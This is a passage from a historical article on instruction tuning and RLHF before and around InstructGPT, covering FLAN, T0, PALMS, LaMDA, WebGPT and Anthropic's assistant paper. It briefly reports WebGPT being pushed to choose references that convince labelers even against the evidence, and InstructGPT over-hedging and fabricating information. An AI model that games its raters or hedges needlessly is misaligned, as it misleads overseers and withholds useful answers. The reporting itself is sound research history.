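Wei and colleagues checked whether the instructions mattered or whether practice on many tasks was enough. They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the name of the task and dataset in front of each input. Both did substantially worse on unseen tasks than the model trained with instructions. However, instruction tuning improved on the base model in only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to. Most of these tests amount to finishing a sentence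 or passage, which a base model already does, so instructions add little.

T0 came from a large collaboration that included many universities and Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions wrote its prompts, and the organizers encouraged variety. In one prompt, the writer claims to be an administrator of the question site Quora and asks whether two questions are similar enough to merge.

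Sanh and colleagues reported T0's median score over all the prompts for a dataset, while GPT-3's published scores each came from a single prompt. To see how much the wording mattered, they tested GPT-3 on the same entailment test with ten different prompts. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt from its own paper, below the published 63.5%. Its median score with the other nine was 53%, close to guessing. Instruction tuning appeared to make a model less sensitive to changes in wording.

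### How large the model had to be

Wei and colleagues tested FLAN's instruction tuning on models of five sizes. It improved performance on unseen tasks at 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but made it worse at 8 billion and below. They suggested that a small model uses up its whole capacity learning the 40 or so training tasks, while a large one has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. On this evidence, the method was useful only to the few laboratories with models approaching GPT-3's size.

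T0's results contradicted FLAN's a month later, showing gains even at 3 billion parameters. Sanh and colleagues offered two possible explanations but tested neither. The first was that T0's base model, a version of Google's T5, had initially trained by filling in missing words, which often prepares a model better for fine-tuning than predicting the next token. The second was that T0's prompts were more varied than FLAN's. Whatever the reason, T0 showed that a group without a giant model could use instruction tuning, and the model itself was free to download.

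Instruction tuning needed little compute for a laboratory that already had a giant model. Tuning FLAN took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, with fewer than 2% as many training steps as pretraining. Performance was still rising when Wei and colleagues added the last of the seven groups of tasks available for the experiment, which gave others a reason to build the larger collections that followed in 2022, including those behind Flan-PaLM and Super-NaturalInstructions.

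### Eighty written answers

OpenAI also used a supervised method to change how GPT-3 answers sensitive questions. In June 2021, Solaiman and Dennison showed in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* that 80 examples were enough to make a clear difference.

Solaiman and Dennison chose eight topics, including health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. On personal appearance, for instance, it should treat beauty as subjective. They wrote 80 questions. Ten were about topics the model had handled badly, and the other 70 covered broad subjects such as history and technology, with questions like "Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?" A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on the answers, looked for remaining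 weaknesses and revised the examples once.

Human raters then scored answers to new questions from 1 to 5 according to how well they matched the intended position. The average rose from 3.04 to 4.23 for relationships, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 for terrorism. Larger models improved more. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the examples, so the models were not just repeating what they had seen. Models tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia also became less toxic, according to an automatic score, but not by as much, so good prose alone did not explain the change. The tuning did little damage to other abilities. On 12 of 18 standard tests, the largest model's accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's.

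An appendix describes preliminary experiments with the 175 billion parameter model that bear more directly on InstructGPT. Solaiman and Dennison measured whether the model answered the question, punctuated correctly and wrote answers of the right length, and all three measures mostly leveled off at around 60 training examples. Getting the largest GPT-3 to answer questions instead of continuing them therefore took very little data, at least for one question-and-answer format. OpenAI withheld the 70 broad questions and their answers, citing its data policy, but the paper includes the training settings and the writer's guidelines. It also refers readers to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where customers could tune the same base models.

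Solaiman and Dennison called the method relatively low-cost, while *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a paper on conflicts of values in GPT-3, describes it as good progress but costly in labor, time and money. Eighty answers are a small expense for a company, but deciding what they should say and paying people to rate the results cost more. Another society might also want to start again with different positions. The quality of the examples also limited the results. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the examples herself, and the model's answers were no better than hers, so the team hired the writer.

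### LaMDA's ratings and filters

Google's chatbot LaMDA came closer to RLHF because it learned from people's judgments of its own responses. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) appeared in January, the same month OpenAI released its InstructGPT paper. The largest model had 137 billion parameters.

Crowdworkers held conversations with LaMDA, and other crowdworkers marked each response "yes", "no" or "maybe" on a set of questions. Was it sensible? Was it specific to the conversation, or would it fit almost any? Was it interesting? A response passed if at least three of five people said yes. For safety, some workers deliberately tried to provoke harmful responses, and three people checked each response against a list of rules. Google collected 6,400 conversations for quality and 8,000 for safety. (The paper puts the number of turns in the quality conversations at 121,000 in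 one place and 61,000 in another.)

Thoppilan and colleagues then trained LaMDA to predict these ratings, so that one model could both write responses and grade them. When a user says something, LaMDA writes several candidates and discards any whose predicted safety is too low. It ranks the rest by

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability of a good rating. Suppose that three replies to the moon-landing request pass the safety filter, with these invented probabilities:

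| Candidate reply | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a great question!" | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| A rocket, two astronauts and a walk on the Moon | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 4.20 |
| The astronauts meet aliens | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.60 |

The user sees the second reply. With equal weights, the reply about aliens would have outscored the empty compliment 2.00 to 1.10, but the triple weight on sensibleness reverses that order.

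This is close to best-of-n sampling, which OpenAI had described in 2020, except that the scores come from ratings instead of comparisons. Google also scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept the best 800,000 and fine-tuned LaMDA to imitate them. The ratings influenced this fine-tuning only through the choice of examples.

Google relied on demonstrations to improve LaMDA's factual accuracy. In another 4,000 conversations, crowdworkers looked up LaMDA's claims with a search tool and rewrote its responses to match what they found. LaMDA learned from these examples to query a search system, a calculator or a translator and revise its response before replying.

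The tuned LaMDA model's responses were sensible 92.3% of the time, and known sources supported 73.2% of those that made factual claims. In a test where LaMDA answered questions as Mount Everest, users found 65% of its messages helpful, compared with 18% for the untuned model. In a music recommendation test, the figures were 57% and 31%. LaMDA still fell well short of the crowdworkers on safety and factual support, even though they were untrained and had little incentive to write well. Making the model larger without tuning did little for safety, which gave even a company that could afford very large models a reason to collect human judgments.

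In April 2022, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described how LaMDA differed from Anthropic's own work. Google had used supervised learning and absolute ratings, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning and comparisons, and Google had not checked for an alignment tax. Earlier studies disagreed about whether ratings or comparisons work better, so Google's choice was defensible. But a yes-or-no rating cannot distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one, and once over 90% of responses count as sensible, that label provides little further training signal. Thoppilan and colleagues themselves described their safety ratings as coarse.

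### What customers wanted and the datasets lacked

Public datasets favor tasks that software can grade, usually those with one right answer, such as entailment questions. A request for a story about a frog in ancient Greece has no single right answer. In a sample of customers' prompts sorted by OpenAI's labelers, about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. Ouyang and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason their labelers preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 data. They add that public datasets rarely contain the variety of requests that users make.

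The instructions also differed from those of real users, and none of the five projects trained on customers' requests. FLAN's instructions were typically a single sentence, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, and those in Natural Instructions were manuals for crowdworkers. Researchers wrote the PALMS questions, and the people who talked to LaMDA were paid to do so.

Still, the goal of a single model that follows instructions it has never seen was public by April 2021, and a way to pursue it with modest resources was public by that autumn. Neither depended on OpenAI's research on human feedback, so both would still exist in the second counterfactual, where that research never happened. PALMS is a doubtful case because, although it used no reward model, it came from OpenAI, and several InstructGPT authors had commented on drafts.

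Google was particularly well placed to develop something like RLHF. FLAN and LaMDA grew out of closely related pretrained models, and Maarten Bosma, Vincent Zhao and Quoc Le worked on both papers. The two projects had produced a 137 billion parameter model that followed unseen instructions and a way to score responses using human judgments, although neither paper combines the two. Google would still have had to train the model directly to produce higher-scoring responses, as university groups had already done on a small scale for translation in 2018 and for summaries in 2019.

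## December 2021: WebGPT and Anthropic's first assistant paper

Two papers from December 2021 came very close to InstructGPT. OpenAI's WebGPT applied nearly the whole recipe to the full-size GPT-3, but only to answer questions using a web browser. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded earlier that year, described an assistant for any text-based task, but reported no reinforcement learning.

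### WebGPT's browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to research a question online and write a paragraph-length answer with references. Nearly all the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

GPT-3 can only read and write text, so the team built a text-only browser. At each step, the model receives the question, part of the current web page and a summary of its earlier actions, and it must reply with a command. For the moon-landing request, it might search for "how astronauts reached the Moon", follow the second link, scroll down and quote a sentence about the rocket. The browser sends searches to Microsoft's Bing and saves each quotation as a reference. The summary is the model's only memory of earlier steps. When the model stops browsing or reaches a limit, it is given the question and its quotations and writes the answer.

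The references were mainly for the labelers' benefit. Checking an arbitrary claim can take expertise and a lot of time, and two people may reach different conclusions, so Nakano and colleagues asked labelers only whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference. They acknowledge that this encourages a model to pick references that labelers will find convincing, even if the evidence as a whole points the other way.

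### From demonstrations to a reward model

The base model could not produce valid browser commands, so contractors answered questions with a graphical version of the browser while the software recorded their actions. The team used the resulting 6,209 demonstrations for SFT of GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Contractors then made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, mostly from the largest models. They rated the sources, marked how well the references supported each claim, and finally said which answer was more useful overall. The team used only this overall judgment for training. Training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings as well did not significantly improve its accuracy.

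A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the whole dataset took roughly 5,100 hours, or two and a half years for one full-time worker. Fifty-six contractors shared the work, and five of them did about half of it. The work was skilled and done mostly by people with university degrees, but a large laboratory could easily afford that much of it.

The reward model used the same formula as OpenAI's earlier papers, with a tie counting as a 50% chance for either answer. About 16,000 comparisons were used to train it and the rest to evaluate it. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by only about 0.4. Stiennon and colleagues had found that size gave the larger gain, so a laboratory could not assume either paper's figures would apply to a new task.

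The team used the reward model for PPO training with a KL penalty and for best-of-n sampling, with 4, 16 or 64 attempts at each question. Because browsing takes many steps, the model wrote 15 extra answers from the same references after each PPO episode, which made training about twice as efficient.

WebGPT's best system used SFT and best-of-64 sampling, without PPO. Labelers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. A model that only imitates its demonstrators should win at most 50% of the time, unless it makes fewer careless mistakes than they do. The 56% result was stronger evidence for training on comparisons than the 2020 summarization work, because the human examples came from paid contractors who followed criteria very similar to the labelers'.

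In a second test, new labelers preferred the system's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The team removed the references for this test and gave the labelers only brief instructions. Nakano and colleagues consider this result the less meaningful of the two, partly because many questions on the forum receive only a few low-effort answers.

The system did less well on unfamiliar questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative. It scored higher than GPT-3 but lower than people. When asked whether a wish made in a dream will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

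### How much PPO mattered

Nakano and colleagues also compared PPO and best-of-64 sampling against the same baseline, an SFT model with 175 billion parameters. The score gap in the table below, log(p/(1 − p)), is the difference in reward-model score that would predict a preference rate of p.

| | PPO | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the SFT model | 58% of the time | 68% of the time |
| Equivalent score gap | 0.32 | 0.75 |
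| Drift from the SFT model | About 12 nats | About 3.2 nats |
| Attempts per question | 1 | 64 |

By this measure, best-of-64 sampling improved the answers more than twice as much as PPO did, with about a quarter of the drift. Using both together was hardly better than using best-of-64 alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. A model that makes 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model can then score the results after seeing what each attempt found. Most of the comparisons involved answers from SFT models and best-of-n sampling, so the reward model may have had flaws that only PPO's answers exposed. PPO also makes a model's answers less varied, so sampling several of them gives less to choose from. Finally, PPO has many settings to tune, while best-of-n sampling has almost none.

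The SFT baseline also needed careful tuning. Adjusting the amount of supervised training and the randomness of the model's answers closed much of the gap the team had first seen between SFT and PPO. Another laboratory could easily have overestimated the value of reinforcement learning by comparing it with a poorly tuned SFT model.

For this task, then, most of the benefit of human feedback came from a good reward model, and PPO was an optional and rather weak way to use it. This does not apply fully to a general assistant. Much of the advantage of 64 attempts may come from the unpredictability of the web, which matters less when a model writes a story or rewrites an email. Best-of-64 sampling also multiplies the computation for every question by 64, and each attempt can involve up to 100 browsing actions. A company with many customers would need that extra computation for every request, whereas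 it would run PPO training only once.

The evidence from OpenAI's book summaries was more favorable to reinforcement learning but harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning clearly outperformed SFT at 175 billion parameters, but their reinforcement learning models had learned from significantly more data. They also had difficulty training on the later stages of a summary, and the last large model they trained was noticeably worse than the one before it. At the end of 2021, there was strong public evidence for learning from comparisons but mixed evidence that PPO was the best way to do it.

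OpenAI presented little of this as new, writing in its announcement of WebGPT that it had used "the same general methods we've used previously". The paper gives the main training settings for all three model sizes. OpenAI also released 19,578 of the comparisons, but only when it revised the paper in June 2022, so other laboratories could not have trained on them in December.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

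In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues set out to build one assistant for all kinds of text-based tasks. They argued that researchers should work on such an assistant directly, because people can test it with any request and find failures that would go unnoticed in a narrower system. They called an AI system aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless.

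A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely and asks for any details it needs. It should also redirect ill-informed requests, such as asking for help building a website in assembly language, which is unsuited to the job. An honest assistant gives accurate information and is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It should also be honest about its own abilities, and not merely imitate a humble expert. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language and refuses to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb.

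The criteria can conflict, as in the bomb example, where helping one person may harm others. Askell and colleagues wrote that the criteria are partly subjective and that whoever deploys an assistant must take responsibility for how it interprets them. They offered no formula for resolving conflicts. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues then borrowed Anthropic's three criteria for InstructGPT.

### A prompt in place of training

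Anthropic's simplest method required no training. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They placed this text before each user's request, so that the most probable continuation was another helpful reply. GPT-3's users had been doing much the same when they phrased their requests as unfinished documents.

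None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the larger models often avoided harmful behavior. The prompt had little effect on the larger models' other abilities. On two coding tests, it made small models worse but improved the two largest that Anthropic studied, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

A long prompt takes up space that the conversation could use, and the model has to process it. The team therefore developed context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would with it. If C is the prompt and X is some other text, training minimizes

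loss = KL( p₀(X given C) ‖ p(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, p is the model in training, and KL is the same divergence used in the KL penalty. In practice, the researchers put the prompt in front of many texts and recorded the 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. They then trained models to make the same predictions without the prompt.

This differs from ordinary fine-tuning on the 14 conversations, which trains a model to predict text like the prompt itself. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list does not start at 64, because fine-tuning trains it to predict similar lists rather than to continue this one.

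On many tests the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones, though people who talked to both preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time. Context distillation played the role that SFT plays in InstructGPT, giving Anthropic a model that already replied to requests. It needed 14 written conversations rather than the thousands of example answers OpenAI's method required.

### Two answers and a choice

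Anthropic's interface let a person ask for help with any text-based task. Two models each wrote a reply, and the person chose the more helpful and honest one before continuing the conversation. Askell and colleagues wrote that they used this interface to compare models and to collect human feedback.

They report using about 6,000 comparisons to rank models. They fitted one score to each model, as in chess ratings, with the same loss function they used for their reward models. The paper reports no reward model trained on these comparisons.

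The ratings also exposed a problem with the labelers. Scores rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, but people preferred the 52 billion parameter model to the 13 billion one only 55% of the time. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two were equally capable, and blamed the simple instructions and the workers' incentive to finish quickly. Stiennon and colleagues had already published a remedy, which was to train labelers carefully and stay in close contact with them.

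### Reward models without many labels

Most of the paper's experiments concerned reward models, which Anthropic calls preference models. The researchers first asked when learning from comparisons works better than imitating good examples. On nine datasets, they trained one model to score the better answer of each pair higher, and another only to predict the text of the better answer. They tested how well each picked out good answers.

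The comparison method did much better on the three datasets where quality is a matter of degree, including the summary comparisons OpenAI released in 2020. It made little difference on the six where an answer is either right or wrong, such as code that passes or fails its tests. This suggested that comparisons would be most useful for the open-ended requests that instruction-tuning datasets lacked. But the experiment measured only how well models recognize good answers, not how well they write them.

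The team then looked for a cheaper source of comparisons and took about 8.3 million pairs from public websites. Most were pairs of answers from the question site Stack Exchange with different numbers of votes. The rest came from Reddit comments and from Wikipedia passages before and after an editor removed vandalism. A reward model trained first on these pairs needed fewer human comparisons afterwards, even when the new task was quite different, such as judging summaries. The benefit appeared mainly in models with more than about a billion parameters.

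The method worked better when the model learned separately that answer A is good and answer B is bad, rather than that A is better than B, even though this discards some of the information in the votes. The change raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average with 500 comparisons from the new task, and by about 2 with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspected that a detailed ranking learned from one website is hard to unlearn when the next task requires a different one, and an experiment with artificial rankings supported this.

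This was valuable to a laboratory without OpenAI's customers because it let the laboratory do much of its reward model training on public votes and spend its labeling budget on the last few thousand comparisons.

Askell and colleagues described RLHF as a more powerful use of preference models than filtering answers. They wrote that one purpose of their experiments was to predict how well reinforcement learning would work as models grew, but they did not report any reinforcement learning runs.

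### What was public on 31 December 2021

By the end of 2021, OpenAI had published work applying RLHF to 175-billion-parameter models on two tasks, and Anthropic had published work on a general assistant that did not use RLHF.

| | Book summaries | WebGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 175 billion parameters | 175 billion | 52 billion |
| Requests | Summaries, mostly of fiction | Questions, nearly all from one forum | Any task in text |
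| Comparisons | Between summaries | 21,548, between answers | About 6,000, between models' replies |
| Reward model trained on those comparisons | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO | None reported |

The remaining step was to combine these methods by collecting comparisons of answers to many kinds of requests, training a single reward model on them, and running PPO on a general assistant. This required no new algorithm. OpenAI had already run PPO on a larger model than Anthropic's, and WebGPT's 5,100 hours of labeling give an idea of the labor likely needed. A laboratory with a large model and staff who had done RLHF before could probably have completed the work in months. Anthropic published its own results with RLHF in April 2022.

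Dario Amodei and Tom Brown of Anthropic co-wrote both the 2017 paper on robots and games and Anthropic's assistant paper, and Amodei had also worked on the 2020 summarization research. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were still exchanging ideas. Jared Kaplan, who led Anthropic's project, gave feedback on drafts of the WebGPT paper, while Jan Leike and Jeff Wu of OpenAI commented on Anthropic's. None of these contacts depended on the InstructGPT paper.

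A team without that experience would have had to build software to run PPO on a very large model from published descriptions. It also had less reason to try, because nobody had shown publicly that a single reward model could judge stories, advice and computer code, or weigh helpfulness against harm when the two conflict. Some results were encouraging, such as the reward models that carried over from Stack Exchange to summaries. But a research manager who read the WebGPT paper closely could reasonably have chosen SFT and best-of-n sampling and left out PPO.

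Far less would have been public if OpenAI had done no research on human feedback. WebGPT and the book summaries would not exist. Anthropic could still have written its prompt and distilled it, since that needed only a large language model. But Askell and colleagues took the formula for their preference models from the 2017 paper, tested the models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, and cited the 2020 results as evidence that human feedback could greatly improve a language model. In place of OpenAI's papers, a reader would have had only the small university projects on translation, summaries and chatbots.

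## January to March 2022: what the InstructGPT paper added

By the end of 2021, nobody had published work on training a general assistant with PPO. OpenAI did so in late January 2022. Its customers had already been using related models for a year, so they could see some of what the paper describes before it was published.

### A year of beta testing

In January 2021, OpenAI put its first instruction-following model, trained only on example answers, on its API as a beta that customers could choose instead of GPT-3. On 27 January 2022, it announced that newer versions were now the default and called them the first use of its alignment research in a product. The paper was already on OpenAI's website when Ouyang and colleagues submitted it to the preprint archive on 4 March.

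For most of the project, OpenAI admitted users to the API beta from a waitlist that began with its own employees. GPT-3 became generally available in November 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*.

Anyone with an account could type in the moon-landing request and compare the two models' replies. With enough requests, a user could learn what the tuned model did well and badly. Whenever someone switched to an instruction-following model, a message warned that OpenAI might train future versions on their prompts, so customers knew their requests could be used for training before the paper confirmed that they were.

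A rival could even have trained its own model to imitate InstructGPT's replies. *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*, a newsletter article about the launch, gives prices of $0.0008 to $0.06 per thousand tokens. At the top price, 13,000 prompts and answers of the average length in OpenAI's supervised data would have cost about $350. The rival would still have needed suitable prompts, and its model would have learned InstructGPT's mistakes too.

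Customers could not tell from using the models how OpenAI had trained them. A customer who guessed in early 2021 that OpenAI had used RLHF would have been wrong, because the first version used only supervised fine-tuning. Which later API models used RLHF became part of the dispute in 2023. Rivals needed the paper to learn how many labelers OpenAI had hired, what the labelers did and how much each stage of training helped.

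### The equations of 2020 and 2022

Ouyang and colleagues call their work a "direct application" of RLHF to a broad range of language tasks. Their two equations support that description, because each differs only slightly from its counterpart in OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper.

The first equation trains the reward model. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and call the preferred answer y₁ and the other y₂. For a single comparison, Stiennon and colleagues used the logistic loss:

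loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

InstructGPT's labelers ranked K answers to each prompt, with K between 4 and 9. A ranking contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The loss for a prompt is the average of the 2020 formula over all its pairs:

loss = −[ 2 / (K(K − 1)) ] × sum over all pairs of log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The four moon-landing answers can illustrate the loss, with invented scores of 2 for the clear one, 1 for the technical one, 0 for the digression and −1 for the one with aliens. If the labeler ranks them in the same order, the three pairs whose scores differ by 1 have a loss of 0.31 each, the two that differ by 2 have a loss of 0.13 each, and the one that differs by 3 has a loss of 0.05, for an average of 0.21. If the labeler preferred the technical answer to the clear one but otherwise agreed, the loss for that pair would rise from 0.31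 to 1.31 and the average to 0.37.

Without the averaging, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four. Keeping a prompt's pairs together avoids the overfitting described earlier. Each answer in a nine-answer ranking belongs to eight pairs, so shuffling the pairs into one dataset would train the reward model on the same answer eight separate times. Keeping the pairs together also saves computation, because the reward model processes each answer only once.

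The second equation is the quantity that PPO tries to increase. In 2020 it was the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y) / π_SFT(y) )

where π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives to the answer, and π_SFT(y) is the probability under the SFT model. The second part is the KL penalty. InstructGPT's version keeps both parts and adds a third:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y) / π_SFT(y) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z)

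Here z is ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. The new term, called the pretraining mix, rewards the model for continuing to predict such text well, and γ sets the term's weight. With γ at zero, the equation is the same as in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with and without the mix, but the name InstructGPT normally refers to those with it.

Ouyang and colleagues also made a practical change that neither equation shows, using a 6 billion parameter reward model and value function for every InstructGPT model. In 2020 both had been the same size as the language model, which at the full size of GPT-3 would have meant running several 175 billion parameter models at once. Ouyang and colleagues found that training the largest reward models could be unstable, and that in early experiments the smaller ones led to equally good results. These findings could have saved a laboratory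 planning its first large run a lot of computing power.

### Each part and its earliest source

The table takes the nine parts of the recipe in turn and classifies what InstructGPT contributed to each.

| Part of the recipe | Earliest public source | What InstructGPT changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and reward model | Christiano and colleagues, 2017, for robots and games; Böhm and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues, 2019, for text | Rankings of four to nine answers; a small reward model for all sizes | Detail |
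| PPO with KL penalty | Jaques and colleagues, 2019, for the penalty; Ziegler and colleagues, 2019, for the two together | A different penalty strength | Detail |
| SFT as the start | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019, as an experiment; Stiennon and colleagues, 2020, as standard practice | 10% ordinary text mixed into the examples | Detail |
| Management of labelers | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | A screening test on sensitive material | Detail |
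| Breadth of tasks | Mishra and colleagues, 2021, with supervised training; Askell and colleagues, 2021, with comparisons | One reward model and one PPO run for every kind of request | Evidence |
| Prompts from real users | InstructGPT, though WebGPT had used questions from a public forum | Customers' requests for most rankings and all PPO training | Data |
| Pretraining mix | InstructGPT | A new term in the PPO objective | Detail |
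| Scale | Wu and colleagues, 2021, for book summaries | 175 billion parameters on general requests | Evidence |
| Proof of commercial value | OpenAI's post, January 2022 | Tuned models as the default for paying customers | Evidence |

None of the nine changes is a new method in the sense that the reward model was in 2017. The pretraining mix comes closest, and one could fairly call it a small new method, but it repairs a side effect of RLHF, and a team could have trained a model to follow instructions without it. The paper's other contributions are the customers' prompts, which OpenAI did not share, and evidence, which takes up most of the paper.

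### Prompts and labelers

OpenAI used a separate set of prompts for each stage of training.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | 31,144 | None | 31,144 |

The nearly 13,000 example answers took less writing than a reader might expect. For many of them, a labeler wrote one instruction with several solved cases, such as tweets marked positive or negative, and software rearranged those cases into several training examples. Half of the answers to labelers' own prompts were also short, at 18 tokens or fewer.

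Ranking four answers to a prompt gives six pairwise comparisons. At that rate, InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts would give about 200,000 comparisons, three times as many as OpenAI released in 2020, and many prompts had more than four answers. But pairs from the same ranking overlap, so they contain less information than the same number of separate judgments would.

OpenAI took no more than about 200 prompts from any organization so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate the data. It also used some customers' prompts only for testing. More than 96% of the text was in English.

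OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do the labeling. It screened candidates on how well they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best, and on how well they wrote replies to delicate requests. Candidates generally needed 75% agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7, although the researchers made the final choice by judgment. The chosen labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, the same rate at which OpenAI's own researchers had agreed about summaries in 2020, even though the tasks were now much more varied. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one person each.

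A laboratory copying this process would also have had to decide what labelers should prioritize. OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues say the latter two are what they really care about. They had not worked out when a model should refuse a request, and InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful.

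### What labelers preferred

The paper's best-known result is that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3 billion parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT model's answers even more often.

| Alternative, all with 175 billion parameters | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
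| GPT-3 with a prompt that encourages it to follow instructions | 71% |
| SFT model | 73% |
| GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN data | 78% |
| GPT-3 tuned on the T0 data | 79% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 4 percentage points. Two of the researchers found the prompt for the second row by holding a contest in which each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3. They might have found a better one with more effort, but careful prompting still closed part of the gap without further training.

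The SFT row matters most for judging reinforcement learning. A month earlier, WebGPT's labelers had preferred PPO to supervised fine-tuning only 58% of the time, and best-of-64 sampling had done better than PPO. InstructGPT's 73% preference rate was much stronger evidence that comparisons and PPO were worth adding to training on example answers. The evaluation also covered stories, advice and rewriting as well as questions.

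However, the SFT model was at a disadvantage. Labelers had written 89% of its training prompts, whereas the PPO model's training prompts and the test prompts all came from customers. Some of PPO's advantage may therefore have come from familiarity with the way customers write. The PPO model also benefited from labelers' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and the experiment does not show how much the SFT model would have improved if labelers had spent that time writing more examples. (Wu and colleagues had made a similar comparison for book summaries, and it favored using both rankings and written examples.) The main results also leave out best-of-n sampling. Ouyang and colleagues mention simpler alternatives, such as imitating a selected part of the comparison data, only as ideas to explore. Their results make a good case for the combination of rankings, reward model and PPO, but they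 do not show whether PPO was the best way to use the rankings.

The rows are also not entirely consistent. The paper's other results place the SFT model above GPT-3 with a special prompt, so InstructGPT should beat the SFT model less often than it beats the prompted GPT-3, but in the table it beats the SFT model slightly more often. This difference is within the margins of error, so gaps of a few percentage points should not be given much weight.

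Labelers also found that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time on tasks that required it to rely only on the provided text, such as summarization, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without such a request. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It did not improve on GPT-3 in tests of social bias.

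Training on human judgments also made the model hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that it depended on too many unpredictable factors, such as the size of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instructions, which asked labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. The reward model seems to have learned to reward hedging in general.

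### The tests against FLAN and T0

To compare InstructGPT with instruction tuning on models of equal size, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the full GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of the FLAN and T0 collections. They used their own reward model to choose the best version from each training run.

Labelers rated the FLAN and T0 versions about as highly as GPT-3 with a good prompt. Ouyang and colleagues describe both as slightly worse than the SFT model. That may understate the difference, because in direct comparisons labelers preferred the FLAN version to the SFT model only 30% of the time and the T0 version only 27%. Training on roughly 13,000 example answers had worked better than training on a million examples from public datasets. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between public datasets and customers' requests, and add that the broadest instruction-following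 model would use both kinds of data.

Converting preference rates to score gaps, as with WebGPT earlier, gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement came from the data and how much from RLHF. A 70% preference for the SFT model over the FLAN version is a gap of about 0.9, and a 73% preference for InstructGPT over the SFT model is a gap of about 1.0, so the two steps contributed about equally by this measure. The estimate is crude, since adding the gaps predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN version 87% of the time, when it actually did so 78% of the time. But it suggests that a rival with good example answers and no reinforcement learning could have achieved a large part of the improvement.

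An obvious objection to all these tests is that OpenAI judged InstructGPT on prompts that favored it. The test prompts came from people using earlier instruction-following models, who wrote plain instructions rather than the unfinished documents that suited GPT-3. Most of the judges were labelers whose preferences had shaped the training.

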